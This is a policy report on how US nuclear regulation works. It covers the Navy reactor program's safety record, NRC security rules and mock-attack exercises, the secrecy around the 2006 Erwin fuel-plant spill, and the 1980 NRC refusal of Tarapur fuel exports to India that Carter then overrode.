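By August 2025 the program had operated 273 reactors for a total of more than 7,700 reactor-years, according to *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*, a story from DVIDS, the military's news service. A reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year. The program claims in the Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy* that there has "never been a reactor accident", nor any release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment.

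"Accident" has a narrow meaning in this claim. Two nuclear submarines have sunk with their reactors aboard, the *Thresher* in 1963 with 129 men and the *Scorpion* in 1968 with 99, and the program counts neither as a reactor accident. Mueller and colleagues explain that a large release would require the fuel to melt and the welded reactor system to rupture. Surveys at both wrecks have found traces of radioactive cobalt from the cooling water but no sign of leaking fuel.

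The *Thresher*'s reactor may still have played a part in its loss. Navy investigators thought a pipe had probably burst and the flooding had led to a reactor shutdown, leaving the submarine without the power to drive itself to the surface. Naval Reactors later changed its procedures so that crews could restart a reactor faster. A definition that covers only damage to the reactor leaves out a case like this, in which the reactor stopped safely but the ship may have needed it to keep running.

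The program's routine releases of radioactivity are very low. Mueller and colleagues report that, since 1971, ships and bases have released in total less than 0.002 curie of long-lived gamma radioactivity a year within 12 miles of shore, which is less than the natural radioactivity in the top inch of soil on a half-acre lot. Farther out to sea, the yearly total has been at most 0.4 curie since 1973.

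*Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026) reports that workers' total radiation dose has also fallen. In 2025 it was about 2 percent of the 1966 peak, although the Navy now has more nuclear ships. No worker has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979. The program adopted a limit of 5 rem a year in 1967, and the equivalent federal limit took effect only in 1994. The program therefore held itself to a stricter rule than the government required for 27 years, which is strong evidence for self-regulation.

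Most of these numbers come from the program. The Navy takes the harbor samples, and a DOE laboratory checks some of them at least once a year. EPA's own harbor surveys matched the Navy's results, but the 2026 report gives no date for them beyond "previously". EPA and the states also checked three former shipyard sites before the program released them for other uses.

There have been some failures and disputes:

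- In 2007 the Navy found that sailors on the submarine *Hampton* had skipped required checks of the reactor's cooling water and falsified the records. It removed the captain.
- In 2008 the Navy disclosed that the submarine *Houston* had been leaking slightly radioactive water for about two years, including during visits to Japan. The amounts were tiny, but it had taken a long time to notice.
- In 2014 the Navy expelled at least 34 sailors from the program for cheating on qualification exams at its training site in Charleston, South Carolina. The cheating had gone on for years.
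- The program cites studies by Yale, New York University and Johns Hopkins that found no cancer risk linked to its radiation. But a federal study published in 2005 found that among workers at the Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine, the risk of dying of leukemia rose with radiation dose.

The first three cases are awkward for a program that relies heavily on honest reporting and training, though the Navy punished people for the falsified records and the cheating.

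GAO had spent years criticizing DOE's weapons plants. In 1991 it examined the program's laboratories and shore reactors, found no significant deficiencies in their environmental, health and safety practices, and told Congress that this was "a positive program in DOE". The review did not cover the reactors at sea, and an occasional audit is a much weaker check than a regulator with inspectors on site. A 2005 White House assessment, *National Nuclear Security Administration*, gave Naval Reactors its highest rating, "Effective", but the rating was for management.

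The Navy's record is excellent, but the absence of meltdowns does not establish that its system is safer than licensing. American utilities have run reactors for nearly 5,000 reactor-years and had one large meltdown, at Three Mile Island. At that rate, the Navy's 7,700 reactor-years would produce about 1.5 meltdowns on average, with roughly a one in five chance of none. Counting the Detroit breeder's partial meltdown in 1966 doubles the utilities' rate and cuts that chance to about one in twenty. The comparison is rough, since naval reactors are smaller and spend much of their time at low power.

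### Did the exemption make the reactors safe?

If freedom from licensing made reactors safe, other exempt programs should have done well too.

| Program | Outside licence | Record |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy | No | No known meltdown |
| US Army | No | Explosion in Idaho in 1961 killed three operators |
| Savannah River production reactors | No | 30 serious incidents from 1957 to 1985, by a Du Pont engineer's count |
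| Soviet Navy | No | Several reactor accidents, including a 1985 refueling explosion that killed ten |
| US utilities | Yes | Partial meltdowns in 1966 and 1979, with no immediate deaths |

The closest comparison is the Army reactor, a small military plant that the AEC owned and exempted from licensing while Rickover was building his first submarines. During maintenance, an operator pulled the central control rod out too far by hand, and the reactor surged and exploded. The design allowed a single rod to start a runaway reaction, the kind of thin safety margin that Rickover's fourth principle rules out. Both programs had the same exemption, so it cannot explain why only the Army program had the accident.

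Having the Navy as its only customer explains more of the program's safety record. The Navy needs reactors that keep working in combat, and a reactor failure under water can kill the crew, so safety and military performance mostly require the same things. At Hanford, by contrast, the plants met their plutonium targets while releasing radioactive iodine over nearby communities. The Navy also needs permission to enter foreign harbors. Its nuclear ships can visit more than 150 ports in over 50 countries and dependencies. Host governments do not inspect the reactors, but they can refuse entry, and one bad accident could close many of those ports to the ships.

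The program also settled on one kind of reactor early. Its second submarine, the *Seawolf*, used liquid sodium as coolant. Sodium reacts violently with water, and the steam generators leaked, so the Navy replaced the reactor with a pressurized-water one in 1960. Every American nuclear warship now uses pressurized water, so a fault found on one ship can lead to fixes on many others.

The program is also expensive. Houston asked for $2.12 billion for fiscal year 2025, an increase of 8.9 percent, and the Navy pays for the ships separately. In 1998 GAO estimated that a nuclear carrier would cost $22.2 billion over its life, against $14.1 billion for a conventional one. The Navy could decide that the extra endurance was worth the money, but a utility with costs that much higher than its competitors' would go out of business.

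Long tenure made the other advantages last. Rickover stayed long enough to deal with the results of his own designs, and in 1979 about a quarter of his headquarters engineers had been in the program for over twenty years. But relying so much on one man was risky, because a careless director with the same powers could have done great damage in 33 years, with no outside regulator to stop him.

The exemption probably helped, because it let Rickover change designs without waiting for a licensing board and kept responsibility clear. It is hard to say how much it helped, because nobody has run a comparable fleet under licenses. Secrecy did not prevent the licensing of the plants that make the Navy's fuel, so it need not have prevented the licensing of its reactors. Australia, which plans to buy at least three American nuclear submarines from the early 2030s, passed a law in 2024 creating a separate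 safety regulator for them. The regulator answers to the defense minister but is outside the navy and the agency acquiring the submarines.

### What other programs could copy

Other agencies could adopt some of Naval Reactors' practices, though Rickover thought that anyone who copied only the easy parts would fail. Any agency with dangerous equipment could require incident reports to go straight to a senior technical official, retest its operators every two years, and have someone outside the local chain of command approve each startup. It could also hire enough engineers to judge its contractors' work; DOE had too few at its weapons reactors in the 1980s. Congress could set a long term and require a technical qualification for another program's director, as it did for Naval Reactors by keeping the 1982 order in force.

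The weapons plants could adopt all of this, and like Naval Reactors they have a single military customer. But they handle many different materials in buildings of different ages, so a lesson from one plant often does not apply to another. The NNSA head is also responsible for both production and safety enforcement, which can conflict. Naval Reactors has a milder form of this conflict, or none, because other officers command the ships.

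An outside review with the power to refuse approval would be more useful for new military reactors on land than for Naval Reactors today. The Army and the Air Force can use the same exemption as the Navy, but they would be starting with untried designs from several competing companies and without the Navy's supply of trained operators.

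## How the civilian regulator polices nuclear security

Naval Reactors does not need a licence from the NRC, but the two private factories that make its fuel do. One of them, Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee, has supplied the Navy since the 1960s and works with uranium enriched enough for a bomb. Its site is on private land, so the company cannot use the exemption for DOE contractors on government land.

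The breakup of the AEC left the NRC responsible for security as well as safety. The NRC may not license anything "inimical to the common defense and security". Congress asked whether the NRC should have its own federal guard force. The NRC reported in 1976 that federal guards would do no better than properly trained private ones, so companies still hire the guards. The NRC decides what those guards must be able to stop.

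### What the NRC requires at Erwin

The strictest rules apply to a plant that holds a "formula quantity" of plutonium, uranium 233 or uranium enriched to at least 20 percent. The formula adds the grams of uranium 235 to two and a half times the grams of uranium 233 and plutonium. The threshold is 5,000, so five kilograms of uranium 235 or two kilograms of plutonium would reach it. The NRC oversees only two fuel plants in this category, Erwin and the BWX Technologies plant in Lynchburg, Virginia, according to its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025.

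The Erwin plant has to measure and account for its uranium closely enough to notice a theft. In September 1979 the NRC closed the plant after an inventory came up short by roughly 20 pounds of highly enriched uranium. It let the plant reopen early the next year, although nobody had established where the uranium had gone.

The plant's armed guards must be able to stop both sabotage and theft, while guards at a power station must plan only for sabotage. Employees with access to the uranium need a federal background investigation and take drug and alcohol tests.

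Erwin also handles several kinds of protected information. The design of naval fuel is classified, so the company needs security clearances for both the plant and its staff. Guard plans and similar details are "safeguards information", which is unclassified, but the law forbids the company to publish it. A lower category, "Official Use Only", covers unclassified papers that officials want to keep from the public.

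In 2025 the NRC carried out six security inspections at the two fuel plants and found three minor violations, all involving access control.

### The 2006 spill

On March 6, 2006, a supervisor at Erwin saw yellow liquid running under a door into a hallway. About 35 liters of highly enriched uranium solution had leaked from a transfer line into a glove box and onto the floor. Uranium in solution can start a chain reaction if enough of it collects in a compact shape, and the NRC found that this could have happened in the glove box or in an old elevator shaft. It concluded that a chain reaction would probably have injured or killed at least one worker. No chain reaction occurred, and no worker was hurt. The plant stayed closed for seven months, according to Physics Today's *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant* (2007).

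The public heard nothing about the spill for over a year. Two years before it happened, Naval Reactors staff had found on the NRC's public website what they considered protected information about Erwin's work for the Navy. The NRC responded by sealing every document about Erwin and Lynchburg. It removed more than 1,740 documents from its public archive and stamped them "Official Use Only", according to CBS News' *Tenn. Nuke Accident Hidden From Public*, an Associated Press story from 2007. It also stamped the papers describing the policy, so outsiders could not easily learn that the policy existed.

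The leak happened in the part of the plant that turned surplus weapons uranium into fuel for power stations, and had nothing to do with naval fuel. The NRC had applied the policy to whole companies, whatever the subject of the document, and its spokesman said the two kinds of work might be hard to separate. Even after the news came out, World Nuclear News' *Military event revealed after over a year* presented the leak as a military accident.

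The secrecy also kept the NRC's own procedures from working. After investigating, the NRC ordered changes at the plant and gave anyone adversely affected 20 days to ask for a hearing. But it announced this right in a document marked "Official Use Only", and nobody asked for a hearing.

The spill became public because the 1974 Act requires the NRC to tell Congress about "abnormal occurrences" at licensed facilities. The spill was one of three that year. Commissioner Gregory Jaczko pressed for the report to name the plant, and the commissioners held a special vote to allow it. The report went to Congress in April 2007, and the Associated Press wrote about the policy in May. At a closed meeting that month, Commissioner Edward McGaffigan said that keeping security information from terrorists was "entirely separate" from an event that could have killed a worker. In July the NRC (2007) published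 the order and an edited transcript of the meeting, and allowed another 20 days for hearing requests.

The NRC did not fine the company, but it rated the spill in its second most serious class of violation and made the company bring in outside experts to review its safety culture. Residents and members of Congress, however, could not check any of this. DOE's weapons plants had operated for decades without such outside scrutiny, which a public regulator was supposed to provide. Two senior House Democrats, John Dingell and Bart Stupak, agreed that the NRC should withhold sensitive security information but said that it had withheld far more than that.

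Most of the blame belongs to the NRC. Naval Reactors had a legitimate interest in particular papers, but the NRC chose to seal everything. That choice is understandable, because an official who releases a naval secret is in immediate trouble, while one who withholds too much will probably never hear about it. Any regulator that handles another agency's secrets has the same incentive, even if that agency has no power over its decisions.

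### Defining the threat to power plants

At power plants, the NRC's main security tool is the *design basis threat*, the attack that a plant's guards must be able to defeat or hold off. It specifies the number of attackers, their weapons and equipment, the size of a truck bomb, and help from an insider. The NRC issued the first version for power plants in the late 1970s. It added the truck bomb after a man drove through the gates at Three Mile Island and terrorists bombed the World Trade Center, both in February 1993. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it increased the number of attackers and the size of the bomb.

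GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) describes how the NRC arrived at that revision, which it issued in April 2003:

1. Intelligence and law enforcement agencies supply the information. The NRC gathers none itself, but its threat analysts read the agencies' reports and secure databases and brief the commissioners in writing twice a year.
2. The analysts screen each weapon and tactic. They drop those more typical of a foreign army than of a terrorist group. For the rest, they consider who has used it and how often, whether that was in a stable country or a war zone, and how well guarded the target was.
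3. The staff show a draft to DOE, other federal agencies, state governments and the industry.
4. The commissioners decide by majority vote. Plant owners receive the details as safeguards information, and the public sees only a general description.
5. Each owner writes a plan for defending its plant. The NRC must approve the plan and then inspects the plant against it.

This process involves a lot of guesswork, because terrorists have seldom attacked anything like a nuclear power plant. The analysts based the number of attackers on the usual size of terrorist cells worldwide. They assumed that several cells would not combine to attack one plant, although several had combined on September 11. Intelligence officials told GAO that they had nothing to contradict this, but they also stressed how little anyone knew.

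In 2005 Congress told the NRC to write the threat into a regulation after taking public comment, and to consider, among other things, large coordinated teams and suicide attacks. The NRC finished the rule in 2007.

### Mock attacks

The NRC tests a plant's guards with *force-on-force* exercises, in which a trained team attacks the plant with simulated weapons. Inspectors first walk the site and rehearse attacks on a model of it. They then write scenarios aimed at the site's weak points, with help from active-duty members of the military's Special Operations Command. The attackers try to reach a "target set", the smallest group of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or the used fuel. A second shift of guards protects the plant while the exercise runs.

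By 1998 the NRC had tested the guards at 57 of the 68 plants then running, and at 27 of them the attackers in the test could have caused a meltdown, according to Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*. Edwin Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, the group that questioned the AEC's experts in the core-cooling hearings. He writes that the plants failed even though they had strengthened their defenses beforehand. The industry then pressed the NRC to end the program, which it did that summer. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the tests, filed a formal dissent. After other dissenters went to the press, the NRC brought the program back.

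The industry next proposed to run the exercises itself while the NRC watched. Lyman thinks the NRC would have agreed if the September 11 attacks had not happened. Instead, Congress used the 2005 law to require exercises every three years.

Results have improved a lot since then. In 2025 the NRC completed 33 exercises at 17 power plants and one fuel plant. The guards succeeded in 30 and failed in two. In the remaining exercise, the mock attackers disabled only part of a target set. From 2018 to 2025 the guards failed eight exercises, about one a year. Lyman says that five to ten percent of plants still fail each year, and the average in the NRC's figures is near the bottom of that range.

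The NRC classed all eight failures as "Green", its lowest level of significance. The details are secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether the rating is fair, though it seems odd for a plant that could not stop a mock attack of the kind it must be ready for. The exercises are also easier than a real attack in some ways. The guards know that an exercise is coming, and GAO saw a case in which they may have learned something about the scenario.

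Cybersecurity inspections now produce more findings than inspections of physical security do. They accounted for 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025.

### Attacks that the plants need not stop

A plant owner does not have to protect its reactor against an "enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or another person. The AEC adopted this rule in 1967, while it was considering two reactors at Turkey Point, south of Miami. A Florida man, Paul Siegel, had argued that the power company should have to protect them against an attack from Cuba. He sued, and in 1968 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rule in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission*. Defending against foreign enemies was the job of the armed forces, and the judges saw no sign that Congress had expected power companies to fortify their plants against them.

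The rule was easy to apply when the enemy was Cuba, but it is much less clear whether "another person" includes a terrorist group. In 2003 the NRC avoided the question. It did not excuse plants from defending against al Qaeda, but it said that a private guard force could not reasonably be expected to stop some kinds of attack, such as attacks from the air, and that the government would have to deal with those.

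The consumer group Public Citizen, a California residents' group and New York State challenged the 2007 rule because it left out air attacks. The federal appeals court for the western states upheld the rule in 2009. The court accepted that the NRC could rely on the military and aviation authorities to prevent air attacks and on the plants to limit the damage, and that the NRC could decide how much to expect of private guards.

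Courts have been less willing to let the NRC ignore terrorism in its environmental studies. In 2006 the same western court ruled that the NRC had to consider the effects of an attack on a planned storage site for used fuel at Diablo Canyon in California. A court in Philadelphia disagreed in 2009 in a case about a New Jersey reactor, so whether the NRC must consider terrorism depends on where the plant is.

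It makes sense not to ask a utility to shoot down an airliner, but the arrangement has a weakness. Every three years, the NRC makes guards show that they can handle the attacks assigned to them, but its exercises do not directly test whether the police or any other outside force would arrive in time.

### Who does what

| Body | Its part in nuclear security |
|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | Supply information on possible attackers |
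| FBI | Supplies domestic threat information, investigates nuclear crimes and joins reviews of plant security |
| Department of Homeland Security | Assesses threats to infrastructure of all kinds, and at nuclear plants concentrates on the area "outside the fence" |
| NRC | Defines the threat for licensed plants and regulates security "inside the fence" |
| DOE | Defines the threat for its own sites and guards them through contractors |
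| Military and aviation authorities | Deal with attacks from the air and others beyond a private guard force |
| Plant owner | Pays for the guards, barriers and alarms |

Homeland Security officials told GAO that nuclear power was one of the few industries whose security the federal government could regulate. For most other critical infrastructure, the department could only advise the owners.

The main overlap is between the NRC and DOE, which guard similar material against different threats. The two agencies used similar intelligence about the size of terrorist cells, but DOE assumed attackers would have some weapons that the NRC left out. The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, says in its *GAO Report* press release that Erwin and Lynchburg prepared for about half as many attackers as DOE's weapons sites did, although they held the same material. The exact numbers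 are secret. If the group was right, the same uranium had weaker protection under the civilian regulator than under the self-regulating DOE, which is the reverse of what happened with safety in the 1980s.

One reason is that DOE pays its guards with public money, while a licensed company must pay for its own and can complain to the regulator about the cost.

### The industry and the 2003 threat

The best evidence that cost influenced the design basis threat is GAO's account of the 2003 revision. The NRC sent out its draft that January and kept analyzing intelligence while comments came in. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, raised three main objections.

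| Part of the draft | The industry's objection | What the staff recommended | What the commissioners decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck bomb | Such a large bomb was unlikely, and some sites had no room to keep it far enough away | The smaller size that the industry proposed | Agreed with the staff |
| Certain weapons | One would cost $1 million to $7 million a site to defend against, and only an "enemy of the United States" would have such weapons | Dropped several but kept others | Removed two more |
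| Violent insider | $2 million to $8 million a site for equipment, plus $5 million a year for staff | Kept it | Kept it, but let plants reduce the risk by screening and monitoring employees |

GAO concluded that this process made it look as though the industry had influenced what should have been an assessment of terrorists. It also criticized the commissioners for having no criteria for what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to do. *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security* went further, saying that the NRC had let the industry lobby its security staff for lower standards.

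Luis Reyes, the NRC's top staff official, replied in a letter (NRC, 2006). He wrote that the agency had normally finished its analysis before asking for comments, had done both at once in 2003 only to improve security faster after September 11, and had since returned to its usual order. He denied that the commissioners had acted arbitrarily and said that detailed criteria could restrict their judgment too much. NRC officials also told GAO that further analysis, not the industry's objections, had led to the changes.

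The NRC's explanation is believable for the truck bomb, since terrorists had rarely used one as large as the draft assumed. It is less convincing for the two weapons the commissioners removed. The NRC's own analysts had reported that one had turned up in weapons caches in the United States and the other was easy to get and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The commission gave no reason in its decision for removing them. One commissioner called them weapons of an enemy of the United States, and another wanted more study of what private guards could handle.

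A regulator can reasonably consider cost, and the industry says it spent over $1.2 billion on security after September 11. But the NRC mixed cost into its estimate of what terrorists could do. If it had said that an attack was plausible but too expensive for a utility to defend against, the government would have known that it had to provide the rest of the defense.

Secrecy probably explains this better than the AEC's old conflict of interest, which did not apply to the NRC because it had no nuclear program of its own to promote. The industry and other government bodies could read the draft and argue about it, but people living near the plants could not. Somebody usually argues for stricter rules at a licensing hearing on reactor safety, but no one represented the public in the debate over this draft.

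GAO later recorded that the NRC had adopted its recommendation to keep the threat analysts away from early negotiations with the industry.

### The 2026 changes

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and reduce "unnecessary burdens" in its security rules. In April 2026 the commissioners voted to change the inspections. The NRC will run mock attacks through 2028, using scenarios that plant owners help write, and will then watch a single exercise that each owner conducts (Safford, *Staff Requirements*, the memorandum recording the vote, 2026). The industry had asked for much the same thing before September 11. The NRC's staff had proposed giving owners a bigger role in planning the exercises, and the commissioners went further (Nuclear News, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026).

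The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) defends the new inspections as a way to focus on what matters most after 25 years of experience, using about half the resources previously needed. Plants must still meet the same security requirements, and the commissioners told the staff to adjust the inspections promptly if performance declines.

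Lyman calls the switch to owner-run exercises "legally dubious", and the 2005 law gives his view some support. It says that the NRC "shall conduct" the security evaluations and must limit conflicts of interest that could affect the exercises. An owner that supplies both the attackers and the defenders has a clear interest in the result. The NRC could argue that watching and grading an exercise counts as conducting an evaluation, but it will find it harder to tell whether performance has declined once it no longer runs the exercises.

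In June the NRC also proposed to rewrite the security rules. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) estimates that the changes would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. Owners would have more freedom to choose barriers, searches and surveillance. A reactor would need no armed response force if its owner could show that no attack within the design basis threat would cause a large release of radiation, even if nobody intervened. This could help small new reactors, for which a full guard force would be a heavy expense.

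The most disputed change is to what guards must prevent. At existing plants, they must currently prevent serious damage to the reactor core. Under the proposal, they would have to prevent a release that exceeds a set radiation dose to people nearby. Lyman objects that terrorists could cause a meltdown as bad as Three Mile Island without the NRC counting it as sabotage, because so little radiation escaped there. The NRC replies that some new designs have no conventional core to protect, and that existing plants would meet the new standard by continuing to prevent core damage.

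A dose limit is reasonable for those new designs. But the proposal would also let owners of existing plants adopt it, and they would then rely on the containment building to hold after an attack meant to make it fail. As of May 2026, the NRC planned to issue the final rule in January 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

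## Export licences shared among agencies: the Tarapur fuel shipments

The NRC also licenses nuclear exports, because fuel or equipment sold to a foreign power station could help the buyer make a bomb. It took over this job from the AEC in 1975. From then on, commissioners who did not take orders from the president could block a sale he had promised to another government.

The problem soon came up over Tarapur, a power station near Bombay, India. In a 1963 agreement, the United States promised to supply all of the plant's enriched uranium for thirty years. India agreed to use no other fuel there, to accept inspections, and to get American consent before reprocessing the used fuel to extract its plutonium. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a different, Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. India called the explosion peaceful, but American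 officials had told India four years earlier not to use American material in any nuclear explosive, as Senator John Glenn recalled at hearings published by the U.S. Senate (1980).

The explosion was one of the main reasons Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Carter signed on March 10, 1978.

### How the 1978 Act divided the work

| Activity | Who decides | The NRC's part |
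|---|---|---|
| Exporting reactors, their major components or nuclear fuel | NRC, after the State Department sends the executive branch's judgment | Decides, but the president can override a refusal |
| Sharing nuclear technology and know-how | Secretary of Energy, who needs State's agreement for the most sensitive kinds | Advises |
| Exporting dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses | Commerce Department | Advises |
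| Reprocessing or passing on American material already abroad | DOE | Advises |

GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981), a review that the Act required, contrasts the NRC's open process with DOE's more closed one. DOE did not routinely tell Congress or the public what it had approved. Its "general authorization" let American companies share civilian reactor technology with non-communist countries without asking first. Other requests needed the energy secretary's personal approval. Between March 1978 and May 1979, the secretary approved fourteen and denied two, after an average of six and a half months. One company that wanted to sell ordinary welding equipment to a communist country said the approval came after the customer had given up waiting.

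These separate controls left a gap. After a two-year grace period, the NRC could not license fuel for a country that kept some of its peaceful nuclear facilities closed to international inspectors, but DOE's general authorization still let companies help such a country learn to manufacture reactors. GAO asked Congress to close the gap because DOE had rejected its proposal for a joint review of the controls. GAO's 1986 report *Nuclear Proliferation* found that DOE still had no objective standards for authorizing exports and had let some sensitive technology go abroad without any review.

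### One application from start to finish

In 1980 two applications for Tarapur fuel reached the president together. Each was for 19,858.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to about 2.7 percent at most, far below what a bomb needs. The first of them went through these steps:

1. **Filing.** The exporter applies to the NRC. Edlow International, acting as India's agent, applied in September 1978.
2. **The executive branch's judgment.** The State Department consults Energy, Defense, Commerce and the NRC, then judges whether the export would be "inimical to the common defense and security". It has 60 days unless the secretary of state allows more time and tells Congress, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 42 The Public Health and Welfare*, an online summary of the statute. State recommended approval on March 28, 1979, after about six months.
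3. **The NRC's findings.** The NRC decides for itself whether the export meets the criteria in the law. The buyer must accept international inspection of the material, guard it, and not use it for any explosive. It also needs American consent to reprocess the material or pass it on. After the grace period, the buyer must also accept "full-scope safeguards", meaning inspection of all its peaceful nuclear facilities by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The NRC may question State. In August 1979 it asked how a change of government in India affected the case, and State took almost nine months to answer.
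4. **The time limit.** If the NRC has not decided within 120 days of State's judgment, the president may take over the application. He has to wait longer if the NRC has opened public proceedings or is still waiting for answers. When State replied in May 1980, it wrote that the NRC's time had expired, but Carter let the NRC finish.
5. **Licence or referral.** If the NRC can make the required findings, it issues the licence. If not, it must send the application to the president. It did so on May 16, 1980.
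6. **The override.** The president may authorize the export if withholding it would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or otherwise jeopardize the common defense and security. Carter did so on June 19.
7. **Congress.** Congress then has 60 days of continuous session to object. Under the 1978 Act, both houses have to vote against the export to stop it.

Before 1978, the president could not override the NRC if it refused an export licence. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act gave him that power, but it also set detailed licensing criteria for the NRC and gave Congress a say over exports the NRC had refused to license.

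### The refusal of May 1980

The commissioners had already divided twice over Tarapur. In April 1978 they split two to two on a shipment and referred it to Carter, who authorized it. The House voted 227 to 181 against overturning his decision. In March 1979 the commissioners approved another shipment by three votes to two.

In May 1980 the commissioners voted four to none, and the absent commissioner, Richard Kennedy, would have voted the same way, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (1980). The chairman, John Ahearne, who had voted for the 1979 shipment, told the Senate committees that there had been little debate this time because the law was clear.

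The main dispute was over when the grace period ended. The full-scope safeguards requirement applied to any application filed after September 10, 1979, and to earlier ones if the first export "would occur" on or after March 10, 1980. India kept several facilities closed to inspectors and had no plans to open them. The second Tarapur application dated from August 1979, so both were filed before the September cutoff. The State Department argued that "would occur" referred to the shipping date the applicant had reasonably planned, which in both cases was before March 10. The NRC thought it referred to the date the fuel would actually leave.

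In *Application of Sections 127 and 128 of the Atomic Energy Act*, NRC general counsel Leonard Bickwit (1980) gave the commissioners the main arguments against the State Department's position. He pointed out that Joseph Nye, a State official, had objected in 1977 that the draft law's deadline would work like a "guillotine". Bickwit also described a 1975 application to send highly enriched uranium to South Africa, on which State had still not given its views. On State's reading, that shipment could go ahead years later without full-scope safeguards, only because it was originally planned for an earlier date.

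The NRC had the stronger argument. State's reading is grammatically possible, but it would have let the executive branch extend the grace period by delaying its own paperwork. State's slowness was part of the reason the Tarapur applications missed the deadline. If State had answered the August 1979 questions by the end of that year, the commissioners could have voted before March 10.

The NRC's second reason came from the 1963 agreement. India said it would keep its promises about Tarapur only as long as the United States kept supplying fuel. If American law cut off the supply, India might feel free to reprocess the roughly 200 tons of American fuel it already had. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky wrote that this fuel contained more than a ton of plutonium. The NRC therefore could not find that India's promises about reprocessing and explosives were reliable. *Proposed Exports of Fuel and Components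 to Tarapur* (Shea, 1980), an NRC staff paper, had reached the same conclusion and recommended sending the applications to Carter.

The commissioners added that their decision "should not be read as a recommendation one way or the other". They had applied the criteria, and Carter was free to weigh other foreign policy concerns. Kennedy wrote separately that he would support an override. Gilinsky warned that if India did not have to meet the requirement, other countries would soon ask for exemptions too.

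### The override and the votes

In *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, Carter (1980) authorized the export of 39,718 kilograms of uranium and replacement parts for the reactors. He argued that refusing would set back non-proliferation, because India could accuse the United States of breaking the 1963 agreement and then reprocess the spent fuel. He also wanted good relations with India after the revolution in Iran and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. He insisted that approving the applications set no precedent because they fell within the grace period.

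Gilinsky objected that Carter's first argument would require the United States to keep supplying fuel until 1993, whatever India did. Each shipment would add to the plutonium in India's used fuel, so the fear of offending India would be even stronger the next time.

The NRC's staff had also estimated that India had enough fuel to run the reactors until at least December 1982. India's fuel factory would need the first new shipment by August 1980 to keep working normally, but Ahearne told senators that the second could wait until about September 1981. Gaps or breakdowns could have made these estimates wrong, and the State Department sent the senators a reply to them. Still, the estimates weakened the case for approving both shipments at once.

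On September 18, 1980, the House voted 298 to 98 for a resolution to block the exports, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* in its documentary history of American foreign policy. (League of Conservation Voters' *Sale of Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980) lists 299 votes for the resolution.) Carter had also lost in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, according to TIME's *Carter Pulls One Out*. He telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One. On September 24 the Senate rejected the resolution by 48 votes to 46 (Voteview's *Key Vote 96th Congress > Senate > Vote 948*), so Congress would have blocked the exports if two senators had changed sides.

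### What happened to the fuel

India received only the first of the two shipments. In April 1981 its foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told parliament that the second had not arrived and that American officials had suggested ending the 1963 agreement by consent (Lok Sabha, *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement*, 1981). In July 1982 the United States proposed that France supply Tarapur instead, under the same agreement. The talks stalled for a time because France wanted inspections to continue after the agreement expired in 1993 (Rajya Sabha, *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant*, 1982). France and India announced a deal that November, according to ThePrint.

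The reactors still needed American parts. In 1983 Secretary of State George Shultz promised to provide safety-related parts if India could not buy them elsewhere, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Shultz pledges India parts for A-unit if it needs them* (1983).

The American supply ended anyway, but India did not abandon the agreement as Carter had feared. Rao said that parts of it benefited India and that he wanted to keep it until 1993 if he could. The prospect of French fuel made keeping the agreement easier, so the outcome does not show that a sudden cutoff in 1980 would have been harmless.

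India never opened all its nuclear facilities to inspectors, so the Act's supporters did not get what they wanted either. In 2006 Congress let the president waive the Act's requirement that it do so, and a new cooperation agreement with India took effect in December 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*.

### What the independent commission added

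The State Department had concluded that full-scope safeguards did not apply to the Tarapur fuel. If an office under the president had issued the licences, it would very probably have accepted that conclusion and approved the shipments without a vote in Congress. Because the NRC rejected the conclusion, Carter had to sign an override, explain it and defend it in both houses.

Carter could have avoided some of this by waiving the full-scope requirement before the NRC decided, although the waiver would also have gone to Congress. Ahearne and another commissioner, Joseph Hendrie, told the senators that with a waiver the NRC might have approved the fuel, though Gilinsky thought it would still have refused. The State Department's legal position let the administration avoid saying openly that it was making an exception for India.

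The NRC also left an unusually full public record, including the order, the commissioners' separate opinions and Bickwit's memorandum. Some of the State Department's material stayed classified, but anyone could compare the NRC's reasons with Carter's. DOE published no comparable record when it let companies share reactor technology.

The NRC's unanimous refusal in 1980 probably hurt Carter in the House, but it is hard to say how much, because many members would have opposed the sale without it. The House had let his first override stand in 1978, after a tied NRC vote, and it voted against him by three to one in 1980. By then, however, the grace period had run out, and India's new prime minister, Indira Gandhi, would not rule out further nuclear tests.

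The NRC's review did not stop the first shipment. A week before the vote, the State Department had told the commissioners that President Carter was prepared to override a refusal, so they could have expected the shipment to go ahead however they voted.

### Should a safety regulator judge foreign policy?

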